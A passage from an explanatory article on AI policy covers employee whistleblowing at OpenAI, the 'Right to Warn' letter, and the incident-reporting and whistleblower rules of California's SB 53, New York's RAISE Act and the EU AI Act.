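The researchers also worry that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. That could be true even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake, and the safest response is to tell evaluators less. The evaluators OpenAI has promised to admit would then learn less from its employees. OpenAI could reduce this effect by explaining which rule the researchers broke, and it could probably do so without revealing the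 information itself.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), the signatories urged companies not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. About half of them signed anonymously.

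California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, grants part of this. It protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to someone at the company with the power to act. It does not protect a leak to a newspaper. It also doesn't cover reports to a non-profit evaluator such as METR, so it might not have helped the three OpenAI researchers even if their account is entirely correct. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

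SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline. Large developers in California must also summarize for the state how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so officials should learn something about models the public has never seen.

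The public will learn much less than officials, because these incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The emergency services office will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. Companies risk less when they disclose incidents confidentially, so they will probably tell officials more than they would tell the press. But campaigners can't use incidents they don't know about, and voters can't judge how officials responded to them.

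In American aviation, pilots report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and publishes many of the reports so that others can learn from them. An AI regulator could similarly describe each incident without naming the company. But there are so few frontier developers that readers would often guess which one it was, so the regulator might have to wait some months before publishing. At the current pace of AI development, the lesson could be out of date by then.
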